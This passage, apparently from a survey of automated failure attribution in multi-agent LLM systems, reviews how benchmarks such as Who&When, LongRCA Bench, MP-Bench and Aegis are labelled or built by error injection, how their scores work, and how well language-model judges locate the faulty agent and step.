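The label is still debatable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues give the root cause as step 73, the first of five price records that the agent wrote in a single output. Step 73 concerns a hotel the team did not choose, so correcting it alone would have left the $317 in the plan. Step 74 seems at least as good an answer. The hotel price is a real error, but correcting it might not have made the itinerary pass, because the official scoring program had failed it for breaking commonsense rules and never ran its budget test.

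When an agent fails to find a fact online, the annotator also has to visit the same pages to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent overlooked it.

### Three experts and three rounds

For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues divided the 184 failed runs equally among three experts on AI agents. Each expert first named the responsible agent, the step and the reason for every run in their share, and flagged the labels they were unsure of. All three then discussed the flagged runs until they agreed unanimously. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed and sometimes changed the ones that looked inconsistent.

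The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the traces, or about 27 minutes per trace. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain.

All three experts agreed on the final labels, but nobody knows how often they would have agreed without discussion. In the first round, each run went to only one expert. When that expert felt sure of a label, a colleague checked it but didn't label the run independently. People are probably more likely to accept a reasonable answer than to reach the same one on their own.

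The written guideline also differs from the formal definition, which picks the earliest decisive error. Under the guideline, annotators should "allow for some subjectivity", choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then choose one of that agent's steps. In the museum run, an annotator who thought the worst mistake was the Searcher's failure to mention the second figure would therefore label step 2 instead of step 1. If no agent made an obvious mistake, annotators must still choose an agent.

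### Agreement before discussion

Chen and colleagues used a similar three-round procedure for TraceElephant, with three annotators who had each spent at least a year developing and debugging multi-agent systems. They also measured agreement in the first round, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The scale is the same as for Cohen's kappa, but alpha also works with more than two annotators and when some labels are missing.

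Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. As a rough illustration, if random labels would disagree about the agent in 70% of runs and about the step in 95%, since a run has more steps than agents, then two annotators would have disagreed about the agent in about 20% of runs ((1 − 0.72) × 70%) and about the step in about 34% ((1 − 0.64) × 95%).

Chen and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial for agents and moderate to substantial for steps. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. His stricter standard would put the step labels just below the acceptable range. Chen and colleagues do not report how many runs had more than one independent label, so the precision of both figures is unknown.

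In LongRCA Bench, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science annotated the traces, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. A language model wrote factual summaries to help them navigate the traces but did not suggest causes. Two or three students independently labeled each of 294 traces, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare. The students in a pair named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%.

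| Distance between the two chosen steps | All pairs | Pairs that named the same role | Pairs that named different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1–5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 6–20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

Nearly two in five pairs of the students' answers were more than 20 steps apart, so many of the students were blaming different events rather than disagreeing about exactly where the same mistake began.

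Two experts settled the disagreements by rechecking the original traces. A final review of all 1,200 traces removed 60 because the cause remained ambiguous, the label was invalid or the evidence was too weak. Even so, most labels began with a single student's reading.

These figures are hard to compare with TraceElephant's because alpha, unlike simple percentages, corrects for chance agreement. LongRCA's traces are also long, averaging 156 steps, and TraceElephant's annotators could see each agent's full input.

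Disagreement on this scale affects what an accuracy figure means. If two students choose the same step only 40% of the time, a program that matches the final label 40% of the time may not be much worse than another student. The disagreement matters less for comparing programs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues rescored six methods on the 294 traces, replacing each trace's final label with one student's label chosen at random. The same method had the best step accuracy in all 10,000 repetitions.

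### Keeping every annotator's answer

For MP-Bench, In and colleagues hired three freelance experts with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI, after interviewing them and reviewing their work on test traces. Each expert labelled every step of all 289 traces independently, without discussion. When they considered a step wrong, they also wrote down why and what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a Magentic-One trace (33 steps on average) and about 14 minutes on a CaptainAgent trace (eight steps).

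Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These percentages exclude steps that nobody marked, so they don't measure how often the experts agreed that a step was fine. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, according to In and colleagues.

To test a language model against the experts' ranking of steps, In and colleagues ask it three times to list all the mistakes in a trace, and rank the steps it names in the same way. To compare the rankings, they use a measure from search engines called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. In its simpler version, a ranking earns

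DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the share of experts who marked the step in position i. Dividing by the DCG of the experts' own ranking gives a score between 0 and 1.

In the museum run, suppose that all three experts marked step 1, two marked step 2 and one marked step 4. If a model ranks the steps in the order 2, 1, 4, its ranking totals 0.67 + 0.63 + 0.17 = 1.46. The experts' order totals 1.59, so the model scores 1.46 / 1.59 = 0.92. Its step accuracy would be 0, because its first choice was wrong.

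When this measure counts only the top five steps, the best models scored 0.58 on Magentic-One traces and 0.81 on CaptainAgent traces, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for random rankings. GPT-5.1's repeated answers also varied in much the same way as the experts' answers. In and colleagues conclude that models can recover the experts' range of views if asked several times.

Asking a model repeatedly seems to help little. In and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and scored the results with a version of nDCG that gives extra weight to steps all the experts marked. At temperature zero, where repeated answers are nearly identical, GPT-5.1 scored 0.552, the same as at the normal setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.587 at zero and 0.592 at the normal setting. Combining different models helped more. On Magentic-One traces, the best trio of models, each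 asked once, scored 0.50, while the best single model asked three times scored 0.44.

### Does disagreement mean that there are several true causes?

Earlier tests had found that models were close to random at naming the responsible step. In and colleagues argue that those tests were at fault because they accepted only one answer when several were reasonable. Scoring against a single label does mark some defensible answers wrong, as the hotel example shows. But the argument is plausible but unproven, because MP-Bench changed the question, the labels and the scoring all at once, and most of its models are newer. A model can also get a good ranking score while often putting the wrong step first. A direct test would use the same models and traces, and compare how often a model's first choice matches a single label with how often it matches any step that the experts consider a cause.

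It also assumes that the experts disagreed because they had different views of a correct run, but they may just have overlooked errors. Suppose that three experts have identical standards, that one error in eight is obvious, and that each expert notices an obvious error 90% of the time and any other error 30% of the time. Of the errors that anyone noticed, all three experts would mark 16%, two would mark 28%, and one would mark 56%. These are almost exactly MP-Bench's figures. The probabilities were invented to fit those figures, so they are not evidence that the experts were careless. But since oversights alone could produce these counts, the counts alone are not evidence of different perspectives.

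Annotators probably overlooked some things because they worked quickly. On Magentic-One traces, the experts spent less than a minute per step, including the time to write their reasons, so they could not have visited many of the web pages the agents had used. The students who labelled LongRCA Bench also improved with practice. In a trial on 100 traces, pairs chose the same step only 24.7% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the main labelling, although the definition of a root cause stayed the same. The traces were different, so practice may not explain the whole improvement.

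Unclear instructions probably contribute to disagreement too. Under the MP-Bench guide, experts had to judge whether each action was correct or incorrect and mark every repetition of a mistake. Yet In and colleagues treat each marked step as one that induced the failure. One expert might mark a harmless wrong click because it was incorrect, while another might leave it unmarked because it made no difference. Annotators for different datasets can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because TraceElephant and LongRCA Bench have opposite rules for missed checks.

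Some runs have several causes, such as the mistakes in steps 1 and 2 of the museum run. If annotators recognise both mistakes, a rule such as "choose the earliest" can still produce a single label. Such a rule doesn't help when annotators disagree about whether an action was a mistake, as the analysts did over whether a team should search the web before writing code.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing each expert the steps that the others marked, with their reasons. An expert who had overlooked a mistake would probably accept it, while one who viewed the task differently would not. The discussions for Who&When and TraceElephant were informal versions of this test, and the annotators eventually agreed on every run. For LongRCA Bench, reviewers removed only 5% of traces for any reason, including ambiguity. This suggests that people can resolve most disagreements once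 they share the evidence and a rule. But annotators may also defer to a confident colleague, and the answers they reject under one rule may still be useful to a developer.

### Letting models vote on the labels

Human labelling takes a long time when researchers need thousands of examples to train a model. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,496 failed runs to train a program that finds the responsible step. Labelling those runs by hand would have taken nearly 700 hours at the pace of the Who&When experts.

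Three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) each read the whole trace and named a step. All the valid answers agreed for 766 runs, and two of the three models agreed for another 346. The remaining 384 went to manual review. About three-quarters of the labels therefore came from models alone. Jin and colleagues do not report comparing these labels with human ones.

Agreement between models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. If the three judges made their mistakes independently, each would need to be right about 80% of the time for all three to agree on the correct step in half the runs. But when Jin and colleagues had three other models read whole traces from Who&When and TraceElephant, the models matched the human step labels only 3% to 27% of the time. The judges may be better than those models, but such a large difference would be surprising. The judges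 probably share habits that people do not, such as choosing the first mistake visible in the text.

The voted labels contain useful information, because the program trained on them matched the human labels in Who&When more often than any other method that Jin and colleagues compared. But voting discards the minority's answer and reasons, which may be the most useful part of a difficult case. The judges also worked only from the trace, so they could not open a web page to check whether an agent had missed something on it. Because Jin and colleagues always blame the agent that acted at the chosen step, their labels cannot record cases where one agent is responsible for an error that first appears in another's message.

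Shared habits are a bigger problem when methods are tested against labels made by models. In AFTraj-2K, another collection that Jin and colleagues use, several models proposed and checked the labels for natural failures. A method with the same habits as those models would score well on these runs, and a person who found the true cause could be marked wrong.

Manually reviewing the runs on which the judges disagree does not solve this problem, because the judges vote unanimously when they all make the same error. Reviewers would learn more about label quality by also checking a random sample of the 766 unanimous labels.

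## Which benchmarks test attribution, and how are they built?

To measure how well a method finds the cause of a failure, researchers need failed runs whose causes they know. They can collect runs that failed on their own and have annotators label the causes, or they can insert an error into a successful run and keep the altered run if it fails. Because the location of an inserted error is known, a program can produce thousands of labelled traces this way.

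### Injecting a failure

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has 12,326 failures made in the second way. As Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain, the error comes from an extra instruction in the agent's prompt at one step, after which the run resumes. Applied to a successful version of the museum run, the procedure would go like this:

1. The Orchestrator asks for "visitors in financial year 2019", the Searcher reports 1,050,000, and the team submits the right answer, 3,500.
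2. A program replays the run exactly as recorded up to the Searcher's turn.
3. It adds an instruction to the Searcher's prompt to report the calendar-year figure, and the Searcher sends 1,200,000.
4. The run continues normally. The Calculator gets 4,000, the Checker approves and the Orchestrator submits 4,000.
5. The answer is now wrong, so the program keeps the trace and labels it "Searcher, step 2". If the Orchestrator had noticed the error and the team had still submitted 3,500, the program would have thrown the trace away.

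Xu and Gao show two real examples from an agent that plays a text game. In one, the agent substitutes a CD for a cellphone. In the other, it declares a book ready to be placed before finding one.

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write errors that suit the task, such as an infinite loop in a program or a plausible miscalculation in a mathematics problem. The types of error come from MAST's 14 failure modes. The software either alters an agent's input or replaces its output, and it can do this to several agents in the same run.

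### What injection gains and loses

Natural failures are the ones developers have to repair. Some come from runs with several errors, an impossible task or a badly designed team of agents. But labelling natural failures is slow, and annotators often disagree.

An injected error has a known location and a successful run to compare it with. It is also decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition, since restoring the original action makes the run succeed again. But it may not be the earliest decisive error. Suppose the Orchestrator asks only for "visitors in 2019", but the Searcher mentions both figures and the team succeeds. If an injected instruction then makes the Searcher report only one figure, the run fails and the label is "Searcher, step 2". A better request at step 1 would also have prevented the failure, so the earliest decisive error is the Orchestrator's.

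A run can also fail for an unrelated reason after a harmless injection, because agents act partly at random. Suppose 60 of 100 injected errors cause failures and the other 40 are harmless, but four of those 40 runs fail because of an unrelated mistake. Four of the 64 traces kept would then have the wrong label. Kong and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing the random seed and setting the agents' temperature to zero, but the altered message still gives later agents new input, which may lead them to make new mistakes.

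The main drawback of injection is that it limits which failures a benchmark contains. Every run starts from a task the team can solve, so the benchmark omits tasks beyond the team's ability and designs that always fail. It also contains only errors that somebody thought to include. An agent instructed to make a mistake may also write differently from one that makes a mistake unintentionally, a problem that Xu and Gao investigated.

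### The main collections

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Source of failures | Who labelled them | Label | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Natural | Three experts | Agent and step | Mean 22 steps |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Natural | Three experts | Agent or component, and step | Mean 25 steps |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Natural | 22 students, then two experts | Role and step | Mean 156 steps |
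| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 | Natural | Human annotators | Kind of error and component at fault | Median 286,000 tokens |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Injected | The injection program; people reviewed 100 | Agent, step and kind of error | Mean 7.5 steps |
| Aegis | 9,533 | Injected | The injection program | Set of agents, with kinds of error | – |
| AFTraj-2K | 1,114 | Both | The injection program; models for natural failures | Agent and step | Mean 11.5 turns |

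The lengths are only roughly comparable because logs divide runs into steps differently. The TraceElephant figure covers only its multi-agent runs, and the AFTraj-2K figure includes successful runs.

Who&When and TraceElephant use the same two agent systems, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, and the same two sets of questions, GAIA and AssistantBench. Jin and colleagues report that Who&When contains 184 traces: 126 short ones from CaptainAgent (98 on GAIA and 28 on AssistantBench) and 58 long ones from Magentic-One (30 on GAIA and 28 on AssistantBench).

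For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues recorded 380 runs, of which 220 failed: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that works on software, so the labels for its failures name a component, such as planning or tool use. A fifth of the failures therefore do not involve choosing between agents. TraceElephant includes the agents' full inputs and the systems themselves, so researchers can change a suspected step, rerun the system and see what happens.

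The runs in LongRCA Bench are much longer. The median trace has 48 steps after the root cause, and 28.4% of traces have more than 100. Zhang, Feng and colleagues point out that this count measures how much the agents did after the error, not how long the failure took to become visible. TravelPlanner supplies 685 of the 1,140 traces, so an overall score mostly reflects performance on travel planning. The rest come from software engineering, command-line work, websites and VitaBench, a set of everyday service tasks. A smaller version, LongRCA-Mini, has 40 traces from each of the five sources.

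MegaRCA-Mix, from *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has even longer records. Its 50 failures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The median record has 286,000 tokens, more than a hundred times the 2,400 in the short part of Who&When. Each record includes the agent's logs, its configuration, the grading program's output and the files the agent left behind. The labels classify the first error that mattered and identify the component at fault, which can be the model, the software around it, the environment or the grader. MegaRCA-Mix is useful for testing whether a method can search a huge record of a recent agent's work, but it is of little use for testing whether a method can assign blame within a team of agents.

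*CatchBench* (2026) lists several other hand-labelled collections, including AgentErrorBench, with 200 traces, and CUAErrorBench, with 204 failed runs by agents that operate a computer. MP-Bench, discussed above, keeps every annotator's answer.

Who&When Pro has far more traces than any of these, from 15 agent frameworks and 26 sets of tasks involving text, images and video. But it is less useful for research on teams than its size suggests. According to *DeFA*, the official protocol measures agent accuracy only on multi-agent frameworks and leaves out three others, including Smolagents and ALFAgent. Those two alone supply 3,587 of the 6,257 text traces. Many runs are also very short. Jin and colleagues report averages of 3.7 steps for data science, the largest group of text traces, and three for coding.

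Aegis covers six multi-agent frameworks and six sets of tasks, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. *VerifyMAS* (2026) counts 24,843 errors in Aegis's 9,533 traces, an average of 2.6 each. The test set has 600 traces, 100 from each set of tasks. The labels identify the agents that the software interfered with and the kinds of error it inserted, but not the steps where it inserted them. When a run with several inserted errors fails, the failure shows that the errors were enough together, but not that each was necessary. Aegis may therefore label an agent as faulty even if the run would have failed without that agent's error.

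AFTraj-2K, introduced in *AgentForesight* (2026), tests methods that monitor runs in progress, so it includes successful runs, on which a method should raise no alarm. *AgentForesight* reports 2,272 traces, while Jin and colleagues count 2,276, of which 1,114 failed. The test set has 163 failures, 108 injected and 55 natural. Xu and Gao note that every coding failure in the test set is injected, while most failures on web research and similar tasks are natural. A difference in accuracy between injected and natural failures could therefore come from the tasks rather than from whether the failures were injected.

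### How the scores work

Most benchmarks report agent accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the labelled agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it identifies the exact labelled step. LongRCA Bench also reports a version of step accuracy that accepts any answer within five steps of the label.

Suppose a judge reads four failed runs. In the first, it names the right agent and the right step. In the second, it names the right agent but a step three places too late. In the third and fourth, it names the wrong agent, and its steps are two places too early and 20 places away, respectively. Its agent accuracy is 2/4 = 50% and its step accuracy is 1/4 = 25%. With the tolerance, its step accuracy is 3/4 = 75%, because the second and third answers also count. A near miss may well lead a developer to the error, but the third answer counts even though it names the wrong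 agent.

On AFTraj-2K, a method receives the run one turn at a time. After each turn, it reports whether a failure has occurred and, if so, where. Only the first alarm counts, so a method that flags the wrong step early cannot correct its answer, even if later turns provide better evidence.

Aegis needs a different measure because its answers are sets of agents. It uses F1, which combines precision, the share of named agents that are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty agents that the method names:

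F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the Orchestrator and the Searcher are labeled as the faulty agents in a museum run. A judge that names only the Searcher has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. A judge that names all four agents has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also 0.67, although only the first judge's answer helps the developer locate a fault. Both score 0 under exact match, which requires the whole set to be right.

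Blaming everyone pays off more when more agents are faulty. If a share p of all the agents are faulty, this strategy has precision p and recall 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

which is 0.40 when a quarter of the agents are faulty and 0.67 when half are. This formula holds for a whole benchmark if the score is micro-F1, which pools the correct and incorrect answers from all runs before calculating precision and recall. Exact match has the opposite weakness, since it gives no credit for finding two of three faulty agents. It makes sense to report both.

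### What guessing would score

A judge that picks a step at random would be right about 11% of the time on a 9-step trace and 2% of the time on a 50-step trace. A step accuracy of 12% would therefore be close to guessing on the shorter trace but six times the accuracy of guessing on the longer one. On the three-step coding runs in Who&When Pro, guessing is right about 33% of the time.

The accuracy of random guessing on a whole benchmark depends on the spread of trace lengths as well as the average. Two traces with 5 and 95 steps have an average length of 50, but a random guess at the faulty step is right 20% of the time on the first and about 1% on the second, for an average of 10.5%. *DoVer* (2025) reports random baselines for Who&When of 19.06% on the short traces and 4.16% on the long ones.

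A tolerance makes a random guess more likely to count as correct, especially on short traces. If the label and the guess are each chosen uniformly at random, the guess falls within five steps of the label about 85% of the time in a 9-step trace, 21% in a 50-step trace and 7% in a 156-step trace. With a five-step tolerance, any step would count as correct in the five-step museum run.

The chance accuracy for naming the agent at fault depends on how many agents there are and how evenly the labels are spread among them. *DoVer* reports random baselines for agent accuracy of 29.10% on the short Who&When traces and 12.00% on the long ones. Some roles are labeled at fault much more often than others, so always naming the same role can be more accurate than guessing at random. On LongRCA Bench, always naming the role most often at fault in each source gives an agent accuracy of 40.3%, although this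 requires knowing the labels in advance.

### Different tests under the same name

Researchers often use only part of a benchmark. *DeFA* selects 300 text traces from Who&When Pro, while Jin and colleagues test on 1,251. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses TraceElephant but discards the agents' inputs, which set that benchmark apart. Raj and colleagues use only the short traces from Who&When, where guessing works best.

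Tests also differ in whether the judge is given the correct final answer, and Chen and colleagues run theirs both ways. In the museum run, a judge given the answer, 3,500, can multiply it by 300 staff to find that the team needed a figure of 1,050,000 visitors. A developer investigating a failure in a product in use may not have the correct answer.

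## How well do language models find the fault by reading the trace?

The way to automate attribution that takes the least compute is to give a language model the trace of a failed run and ask which agent and step caused the failure. The model acts as a judge and changes nothing in the system, so it can only reason about whether a correction would have made the run succeed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises this limit. As of late 2026, good judges identify the labelled step in about half of short traces and about a third of longer ones.

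### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues introduced three procedures that researchers still use for comparison. In the first, called all-at-once, the judge receives the user's question and the whole trace and names an agent and a step in one answer. Seeing what happened after each mistake helps it choose the agent, but it must also give the step's exact position in a long text. Under the original prompt, the judge has to count the entries from zero, so it can recognise the right message and still give the wrong number.

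In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the trace up to step 1 and decides whether that step contains an error that could hinder the solution. If it finds none, it reads up to step 2, and continues this way until it reports an error. The search ends there, so the judge never sees whether a later agent repaired the error, and a single false alarm before the real error makes the answer wrong. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps has an 81% chance of reaching an error at step 5, but only an 8% chance of reaching one at step 50. The prompt includes an instruction not to be overly critical, which should reduce false alarms but makes the judge more likely to miss a subtle omission. In the museum run, a judge that accepts "visitors in 2019" at step 1 will probably stop at the Searcher's report instead.

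The third procedure is binary search. The judge decides which half of the trace contains the most critical mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. A 50-step trace takes six decisions, so a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time finds the step in 26% of traces. After the first decision, the judge also no longer sees the other half of the trace, which may include a later message showing that an early figure was wrong.

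In binary search, a judge that favours one half of the trace will repeat that error at every division. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) ran binary search on all 1,140 traces of LongRCA Bench with two recent models. One found 3.5% of the labelled steps and the other found none, as would happen if that model nearly always chose the same half.

The procedures also differ in how much text the model reads. If all the steps are equally long, the model reads a 50-step trace once with all-at-once and the equivalent of about two traces with binary search. With step-by-step, it rereads all the earlier steps before each new one, so it can read the equivalent of more than 25 traces. On the long traces in Who&When, Zhang and colleagues measured averages of about 17,000 tokens for all-at-once, 35,000 for binary search and 88,000 for step-by-step.

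### GPT-4o in 2025

The most quoted results from that study, which used GPT-4o as the judge, are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. No single procedure achieved both. All-at-once named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 8.7% of the time, while step-by-step scored 32.1% and 14.2%. These figures average four tests, on short and long traces, with and without the correct answer to the user's question. The results with the correct answer were:

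| Procedure | Agent, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, short traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step-by-step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

On short traces, all-at-once was worse than random choice at identifying the faulty step, and so were the other two procedures when the judge did not have the correct answer. Accuracy fell steeply with length, and in traces of 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures found almost none of the labelled steps. Reasoning models of the time didn't solve the problem. OpenAI's o1 scored at most 13.8% on the long traces.

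A score below chance suggests a systematic error, and miscounting is a likely one. When Luo and colleagues repeated all-at-once on the 58 long traces with three much newer models, each model named the labelled step in two traces (3.4%), although they named the right agent in 53% to 62%. The same models named the labelled step in 21% to 29% of traces with a different prompt, which also presents the whole trace at once but guides the model's reasoning about causes, so the old prompt probably caused much of the failure. Zhang, Feng and colleagues, who created LongRCA Bench, got at least 30% from all-at-once on Who&When as a whole, while Luo and colleagues got 17% with a slightly newer version of the same model. How researchers set up a procedure can evidently matter as much as which model they use.

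Zhang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that used all-at-once to identify the agent and then step-by-step to check only that agent's steps. Its step accuracy on the long traces was 12.3%, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step alone, a gain of two or three traces out of 58. The hybrid used about 149,000 tokens per trace, and it cannot find the right step if all-at-once identifies the wrong agent.

### What current models achieve

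In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported much better results on Who&When:

| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
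| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

They apparently used the step-by-step procedure, because the small models they list alongside these have exactly the same scores as in their step-by-step tests.

Zheng and colleagues do not state how many traces they tested, but every score for short traces is a multiple of 1/63, and every score for long traces is a multiple of 1/28. Who&When has 126 short and 58 long traces, so they seem to have tested on about half of each and kept the rest for training. The confidence intervals are wide because the samples are small. The best step result on short traces is 33 out of 63, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 64%. The best on long traces is 11 out of 28, with an interval of 24% to 58%, and the 82% for the agent has an interval of 64% to 92%. The best and worst models on long traces differ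 by only four traces, which is too small a difference to rank them by.

Luo and colleagues compared six methods on all 184 traces, which makes their study a useful check. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the correct answers. One method had the best step accuracy on short traces, 52.4% (interval 44% to 61%), and another had the best on long traces, 36.2% (25% to 49%). These results are close to those of Zheng and colleagues.

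Among the small open models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which have at most seven billion parameters, larger models weren't reliably better at this task. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is true of larger models in general, but every commercial model in the table did much better than the best of the small ones, which named the step in 22% of short traces and 11% of long ones by the same procedure. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may be out of date.

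Failures are much easier to attribute in some kinds of trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent traces in Who&When Pro from its tests because attribution on them is nearly saturated. The scores also count only answers that match a single label, which In and colleagues consider too strict, and a judge can match the label without understanding the failure.

### Finding an early error in a long trace

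The traces in LongRCA Bench are on average about three times as long as the long ones in Who&When. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods on them. The methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, and were not given the correct answers. The best method, ECHO, named the labelled step in 13.2% of traces. It organises the trace at several levels of detail and takes a vote among several analyses.

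Their own method, Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA), reached 24.1%. It works as follows:

1. The model summarises the trace one segment at a time and proposes steps that may have contributed to the failure.
2. A program retrieves the original text of those steps, so that the final judgement does not depend on summaries alone.
3. For each step, the program looks for the most recent handoff that could have told the agent what to do.
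4. The model compares the instruction with the action. If the instruction already contained the error, the model can choose the handoff as the root cause.

In the museum run, the model might first propose the Searcher's report. The program would then retrieve the Orchestrator's request. Comparing that request with the user's question would show that "financial" was already missing, so the model could correctly choose step 1.

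Part of RCTA's advantage may come from using the same rule about inherited errors as the benchmark's annotators. Its lead was largest on software repairs, where the traces record explicit handoffs. But on a 200-trace subset, it still led ECHO by an average of 8.3 percentage points across four models after the researchers left out those repairs. Removing any one of four components lowered RCTA's score, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so it isn't clear which part of the method helps most.

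A stronger model helps somewhat. On the same subset, GPT-5.6 Sol found the labelled step in 17% of traces with all-at-once and 30% with RCTA. In 56 of the 200 traces, no combination of the six methods and four models found the labelled step. Some of those labels may be doubtful, since the student annotators often disagreed.

These comparisons don't prove that length causes the errors, because the long traces also come from different tasks and systems than the short ones. On LongRCA Bench, ECHO's accuracy fell from 28% on traces of up to 63 steps to 6% on traces of more than 220, but the mix of tasks also changed.

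An experiment by Luo and colleagues is more informative because it varies the input for the same traces. Their method, CoLFA, starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated details, such as an unusual number, back to earlier steps. It shows the judge those steps in detail and the rest in outline. When the researchers gave the judge every step in full with the same prompt, step accuracy on LongRCA Bench fell from 21.8% to 17.9% with one model and from 23.6% to 19.3% with another, while the token count more than doubled. Irrelevant and repeated text therefore seems to cause some of the drop, although CoLFA also gives the judge fewer steps to choose from. In traces from teams of agents, however, CoLFA left out the labelled step 21% of the time, so the judge could not choose it.

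### Missing inputs and missing answers

More text can also help if it contains the right information. Chen and colleagues gave a judge the same TraceElephant runs with different parts of the record removed. The judge was an agent that could look up parts of the trace as needed.

| What the judge could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No role instructions, tools or system description | 57% | 23% |
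| No inputs to individual steps | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs made the trace shorter but cut step accuracy by more than a third. Even without them, a judge can often guess the responsible agent from the roles and the final mistake, which may be why agent accuracy fell less.

With full traces, the all-at-once method also identified the faulty step more often than the step-by-step method (28.1% vs. 16.7%), the reverse of the 2025 result. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with the longer inputs when it had to reread them at every step. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

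Giving the judge the correct answer to the user's question helps less than giving it the inputs. Without the answer, the same judge's step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% and its agent accuracy from 65.9% to 59.1%. A judge that could also re-run the system from a suspected step lost about as much accuracy without the answer, though its step accuracy with the answer was slightly higher, at 33.3%.

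### Asking the judge to keep searching

A judge that uses tools to read a very long log may settle on a plausible explanation before opening the relevant file. Raj and colleagues address this with Continual Search, which prompts the judge three more times after its first diagnosis to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hasn't yet examined. As a control, they asked another copy of the judge only to reconsider and recheck its answer.

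On the 50 very long records of MegaRCA-Mix, Continual Search raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.471 to 0.608, roughly seven more correct diagnoses, while reconsideration alone raised it to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, both approaches raised F1 from 0.356 to 0.569, so the instruction to look for new evidence added nothing for that model. These scores measure whether the judge identified the right kind of error and component, so they aren't comparable with step accuracy.

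The extra prompts were particularly useful for failures caused by the benchmark, such as a grader that did not match the instructions. Opus 4.8 identified 5% of these on its first pass. After one more prompt it identified half, without wrongly blaming the benchmark for any other failure. A developer who accepted the first diagnosis would often have tried to fix an agent that had worked correctly.

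More searching helps only if the first pass missed relevant evidence. On TRAIL, where the median trace has 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 had read about 20,000 tokens of distinct evidence after its first pass and 24,000 after its last. Its score rose from 0.482 to 0.543. On the shorter Who&When traces, the judge had usually read everything in the first pass, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because repeated challenges made it abandon correct answers. Continual Search also did not improve results on the largest third of the MegaRCA-Mix records, so very long logs remain difficult.

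### Information in the model's activations

A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to register the error. Zheng and colleagues looked for signs of it in the model's activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it reads. They took the activations x at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

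s(x) = w · x + b.

Zheng and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b on labelled traces so that the step at fault would score higher than the others. On a new trace, the probe chooses the step with the highest score. For Qwen 7B, a small open model, the best of three prompting procedures identified the step at fault in 14.3% of short traces, while the probe identified it in 47.6%. On long traces, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. They call this difference between prompting and the probe a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

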